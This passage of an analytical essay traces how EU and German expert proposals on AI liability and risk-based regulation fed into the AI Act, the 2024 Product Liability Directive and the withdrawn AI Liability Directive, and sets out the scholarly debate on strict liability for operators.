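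The victim would generally still have to prove what caused the harm, but the group listed circumstances in which courts might relax this requirement. In one of its examples, a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian for unknown reasons. The robot may have been defective, the retailer may have missed an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may also have interfered with it, or teenagers may have jumped on it. If the causes for which the retailer is responsible are together significantly more likely than the others, the retailer should have to prove that none of them caused the injury. The burden of proving causation, fault or a defect could also shift if a producer or operator broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

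Bertolini and Episcopo doubted that this would help people with small claims. A company could avoid the presumption by handing over its full logs, and the victim would then have to pay an engineer to find and interpret the relevant entries. Proving that a company broke a safety rule can be just as expensive. They would not have required the victim to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, but would have let the company contest both. Under the group's proposals, courts deciding whether to relax the proof of causation should consider how comprehensible the data are, which partly meets this objection. But a victim would have to go to court to find out whether a judge agreed, and few people would take that risk over a small loss such as a damaged bicycle.

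### Spindler's chapter on users and robots

Spindler also wrote about these questions under his own name in a 2019 chapter, "User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things and for Robots". It appeared in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, edited by Sebastian Lohsse, Reiner Schulze and Dirk Staudenmayer. The EU liability expert group cited another chapter from the book, by Bernhard Koch, when it warned that victims would try to look behind an electronic person for someone with money.

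The chapter shows that Spindler was working on operators' liability at about the time the group was writing its report. It covers the liability of users and strict liability, which overlap with the group's findings on operators. The overlap does not show that he favoured strict liability for delivery robots or devised the distinction between frontend and backend operators. The group recorded that its members had debated whether owners or producers should bear strict liability, but not which side each member took.

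## What reached EU law, and what Spindler thought of the drafts

On 19 February 2020, four months after the Data Ethics Commission delivered the Opinion, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI and a companion report on safety and liability. The White Paper mentions the Data Ethics Commission. The companion report never cites it, but cites the EU liability expert group several times.

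### One sentence in the White Paper

The European Commission mentioned the pyramid in one sentence of its White Paper, reporting that the German Data Ethics Commission had called for "a five-level risk-based system of regulation", from no rules for the most innocuous AI systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous. It listed this with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme as examples of what member states were doing in the absence of a common framework, and warned that separate national rules could fragment the single market. The European Commission therefore cited the pyramid as a reason for the EU to act, but did not recommend it as a model.

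The European Commission's own plan had only two classes of application, and new mandatory requirements would apply only to the high-risk class. An application would be high-risk if it belonged to a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would not be high-risk, because its use is not risky even though its sector is. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would count as high-risk in any sector.

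In its *Stellungnahme zum Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), the German government asked for more than two risk classes, graded by the size and likelihood of harm, with no special controls on applications that could do no harm. It also argued that a definition of high risk that needed exceptions from the outset should be reconsidered. The request broadly matches the Data Ethics Commission's Opinion and uses its term *Schädigungspotenzial* (potential for harm), but the government did not name the Commission.

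The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), part of the groundwork for the AI Act, also covers the pyramid, at greater length. It describes all five levels and points out that the German scheme, unlike the White Paper's, had more than two classes and applied regardless of sector. The study is less reliable on liability, because it says the Data Ethics Commission wanted operators to bear "vicarious (strict) liability for any potential damage", which goes far beyond recommendation 74 on machine helpers.

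In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with several classes of risk and a ban on the highest. Wendehorst later claimed that the pyramid guided the drafting. This is plausible, because the European Commission's preparatory papers included the pyramid and a large member state had asked for something similar. But graded schemes did not come only from Germany. The same study describes a framework from Singapore that rates AI by the probability and severity of harm, and notes that several replies to the White Paper consultation had proposed that approach.

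Wendehorst (2021) was more guarded when the draft was new. In *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, a presentation comparing the draft with the Opinion, she found many of the German points "generally reflected", including the risk-based approach and the role of sectoral authorities. But she warned that a similar pyramid in similar colours should not distract from "very important differences".

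### The pyramid and the finished Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers less than the Data Ethics Commission wanted. Wendehorst had counted the 2021 draft's broad definition of AI among the points taken from the Opinion, but the legislature narrowed it. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content, and the recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. A short formula that a statistician devised for scoring a bank's applicants would probably fall outside the Act, even if it were unfair.

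The Act is usually described as having four levels. Forbidden practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems. Below them are systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Everything else is free of special duties. The high-risk class covers roughly what the Opinion divided between Levels 3 and 4, so the Act avoids the distinction between "significant" and "serious" harm that Bitkom had found hard to draw. Much of the Opinion's Level 2 has no equivalent in the Act. For example, an online shop whose prices follow demand would not have to publish a risk assessment.

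The method of classification also differs. The Data Ethics Commission wanted an assessor to weigh the severity and likelihood of harm for each system in its setting. The EU legislature did most of the weighing itself and put the results in a list. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on that list, so a small bank whose loan officer reads every file is in the same class as a dominant agency whose scores trigger automatic refusals. (Systems that do not materially influence a decision are exempt unless they profile individuals, as credit scoring does.) The Opinion's criteria could have put the two at different levels. The list settles who classifies an individual system, which the Opinion left open, and lets a company look up its obligations. But it ignores differences in scale and human control, and lawmakers have to keep it up to date.

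The final Act's bans are broader than the draft's. Wendehorst had asked why the draft prohibited manipulation only if it caused physical or psychological harm, and why it prohibited social scoring only by public authorities. The final Act refers to significant harm in general and forbids social scoring by companies too. It also adds new bans, including one on emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety purposes. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities resembles the Opinion's first recommendation, but the idea is so general that it could have come from many places.

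The Act departs furthest from the pyramid on prior approval. The Data Ethics Commission had considered licensing from Level 3 and a live interface for regulators at Level 4. Under the Act, most providers of systems on the high-risk list check their own compliance before selling them. An outside body examines some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices for which EU safety law already requires it. Wendehorst questioned whether this was appropriate. She also criticised the draft for giving affected people no right to an explanation. The legislature added one. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can generally ask the operator what part the system played in the decision.

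Neither the Opinion nor the 2021 draft of the Act contains anything comparable to the final Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Criticality depends on how someone uses a system, and a model that can both write poems and screen job applicants has no single use to assess. The Act therefore treats the model separately. Its provider must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the law presumes a "systemic risk" and the provider must also test the model for dangers and reduce them. This threshold is based on the size of the technology, whereas the Data Ethics Commission wanted to judge the whole sociotechnical system around it.

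The first bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, which concern far more companies than the bans do, were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

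### From the expert group to two draft directives

The EU expert group's influence is easier to document on liability. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) attributes three ideas to the group by name. The first was to ease the victim's burden of proof when an operator had broken a safety rule, and the second was strict liability for devices that move in public spaces, such as delivery robots. The third concerned defendants who had kept no logs or refused to hand them over. The European Commission did not commit to any of these ideas, but it asked for views on whether strict liability was needed and whether it should come with compulsory insurance.

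The European Parliament went further in October 2020, when it proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. The proposal distinguished between frontend and backend operators, unusual terms that the expert group had used to draw the same distinction a year before. Matching vocabulary is weaker evidence of influence than a citation, but coincidence is hard to believe here.

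The European Commission took a different approach in September 2022, when it published two draft directives. One would replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would help victims who sue under national fault-based rules. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, called the focus on producers rather than operators the central policy decision behind both drafts.

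The AI Liability Directive would have dealt only with evidence and created no new ground for compensation. If a retailer had ignored the instruction to keep its delivery robot off icy pavements and the robot had skidded into a pedestrian, she would have had to prove that the retailer was careless and that the robot's movement injured her. The court could then have presumed that the carelessness led to the movement, unless the retailer disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The directive put off strict liability for operators to a review some years later.

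Governments and Parliament never agreed on this draft. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to withdraw it, and did so later that year. In the opening chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, Clemens Danda expects the new Product Liability Directive to become more important because it is the only one of the two reforms to survive.

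### What changed for producers

The 2024 Product Liability Directive settles a long dispute by treating software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine, as a download or from the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. According to Danda, most German lawyers already considered software a product under the 1985 directive, but victims can now rely on the text of the new one. Danda traces the reform partly to the EU liability expert group and partly to the European Parliament's earlier work on robots.

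As the expert group had proposed, the producer's responsibility now continues after the sale, covering updates under the producer's control and any failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective.

The new rules on evidence also resemble the expert group's proposals. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the producer to disclose relevant evidence. If the producer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage.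 The producer can rebut all of these presumptions. Contributors to the volume by Ebers and colleagues largely agree that the new rules create new uncertainties, and that some of them repeat what national courts were already doing.

The legislature did not follow the expert group on the development risk defence. It kept the defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but member states may restrict it. The directive extends compensation to medically recognised psychological harm and to the loss of private data. Danda warns that the data category is open-ended, since it is unclear whether it includes digital assets with a monetary value. The directive otherwise excludes purely financial losses.

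The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until the same date to change their national law. For Germany that means reforming its Product Liability Act, the subject of Schmidt-Kessel's opinion on the Bundestag's website. The German government had supported part of the change in its 2020 reply to the White Paper, where it wanted the directive to cover software whether or not it was built into a physical object. It was much less willing to change the burden of proof, and thought lawmakers should do so only if there was evidence of real difficulties in practice.

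### The four recommendations in 2026

Recommendation 72 called for a thorough review of liability rules that was not limited to AI. Lawmakers have done this at least for producers, since the new directive covers lawnmowers as well as learning software. Recommendation 73 opposed making machines legal persons, and neither the AI Act nor the directive creates an electronic person. Wagner opposed the idea for a reason similar to the expert group's, and added that lawmakers who want to limit firms' liability can openly set a cap.

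In recommendation 75, the Data Ethics Commission was most confident that the 1985 directive would need to be amended and connected to product safety standards, and the EU later did both. The Data Ethics Commission also said that changes to fault-based liability and new forms of strict liability might be necessary. The changes to fault-based liability failed with the AI Liability Directive, and the European Commission never formally proposed new forms of strict liability.

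Recommendation 74 has fared worst, although it was the most concrete. EU law contains no general rule that makes an operator liable for a machine as it would be for a human helper. Such a rule would not have fitted into either draft directive, since one dealt with producers and the other left the grounds of liability to national law. Germany could have extended Section 278 of its Civil Code without EU legislation, but its ministries saw little need. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* records that the economics ministry had rejected additional liability rules for AI in April 2019, before the Opinion appeared. The federal government wrote in 2020 that German law could in principle cope with damage caused by AI.

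The bank customer whom software mistook for a defaulter has therefore gained little from the reform. Her lost deposit is a purely financial loss, so she has no claim against the software's producer under the new directive. Her legal position against the bank is the same as it was in 2019, except that once the high-risk rules apply, she will be able to ask the bank to explain the part the software played.

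### Spindler and the case for stricter liability

Spindler commented on both sets of drafts. His article on the AI Act proposal, *Der Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für eine Verordnung zur Regulierung der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Spindler 2021), appeared in the June issue of the journal Computer und Recht, about two months after the proposal was published. According to its subtitle, the article covers the proposal's approach, instruments, quality and context.

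His view of the liability drafts is clearer. In January 2023, eight months before his death, Spindler (2023), in *Different Approaches for Liability of Artificial Intelligence*, described the proposed Product Liability Directive as seemingly "revolutionary" because it treated software as a product. He thought the AI Liability Directive mainly helped claimants prove causation and otherwise relied on national law. He argued for a stricter model of liability, but the abstract does not specify whether it should apply to producers or operators, so this alone does not show that he supported the Parliament's plan. The paper also appeared in a 2023 volume on liability for AI, to which Wendehorst and Borges, two of his colleagues from the expert group, contributed.

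Wagner agreed with Spindler about the product liability draft, which he called "a great leap forward", and doubted whether the second directive was needed. But he welcomed "emphatically and without reservations" the European Commission's refusal to make operators strictly liable. He argued that the owner of a self-driving car has no more influence on its driving than a passenger has on a bus, and that someone who cannot prevent an accident by taking more care should not have to pay for it. The owner could drive less, but a manufacturer that bears the cost of accidents can encourage that by charging according to use. Operators would still be liable for carelessness, and under existing strict liability rules for things like cars.

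This argument works well for the car's passenger but less well for a retailer with a fleet of delivery robots, because the retailer chooses the routes, hours and maintenance. Wagner also presents it as an argument about preventing harm. If a robot injures a pedestrian and no defect or carelessness can be proved, she gets no compensation, even if the manufacturer has better incentives to prevent such injuries.

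The German government was willing to consider strict liability for operators if the object was especially dangerous, the producer's liability was insufficient, and the people who encountered the object had not chosen the risk. But it wanted to decide this separately for each type of object, and at national level. It feared that an EU rule for AI in general could subject conventional and self-driving cars to different liability rules for decades.

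In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) starts from compensation and reaches the opposite conclusion to Wagner's. He recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, placed on a single operator who controls the system and profits from it. The victim would have one party to sue and would not need to prove fault or a defect. The operator could insure itself, include the cost in its prices and recover money from others in the supply chain. He considers the 2024 directive a set of procedural improvements to a law that rarely helped victims, because it still depends on a defect and keeps the defence of undiscoverable risks. He rated the AI Liability Directive even lower, arguing that adopting it unchanged would have been worse than withdrawing it, since it would have left national laws as fragmented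 as before and blocked a better European rule.

In 2021, Bertolini and Episcopo criticised the expert group's idea of high risk as circular. The AI Act has since supplied a list of high-risk systems, which removes much of that difficulty. But the legislature wrote the list to protect fundamental rights as well as physical safety, so it includes software that marks exams or ranks job applicants. Such systems can seriously wrong people without causing the injury or property damage that strict liability usually covers. A strict liability rule tied to the list would need its own definition of compensable damage, or it would do little for rejected applicants.
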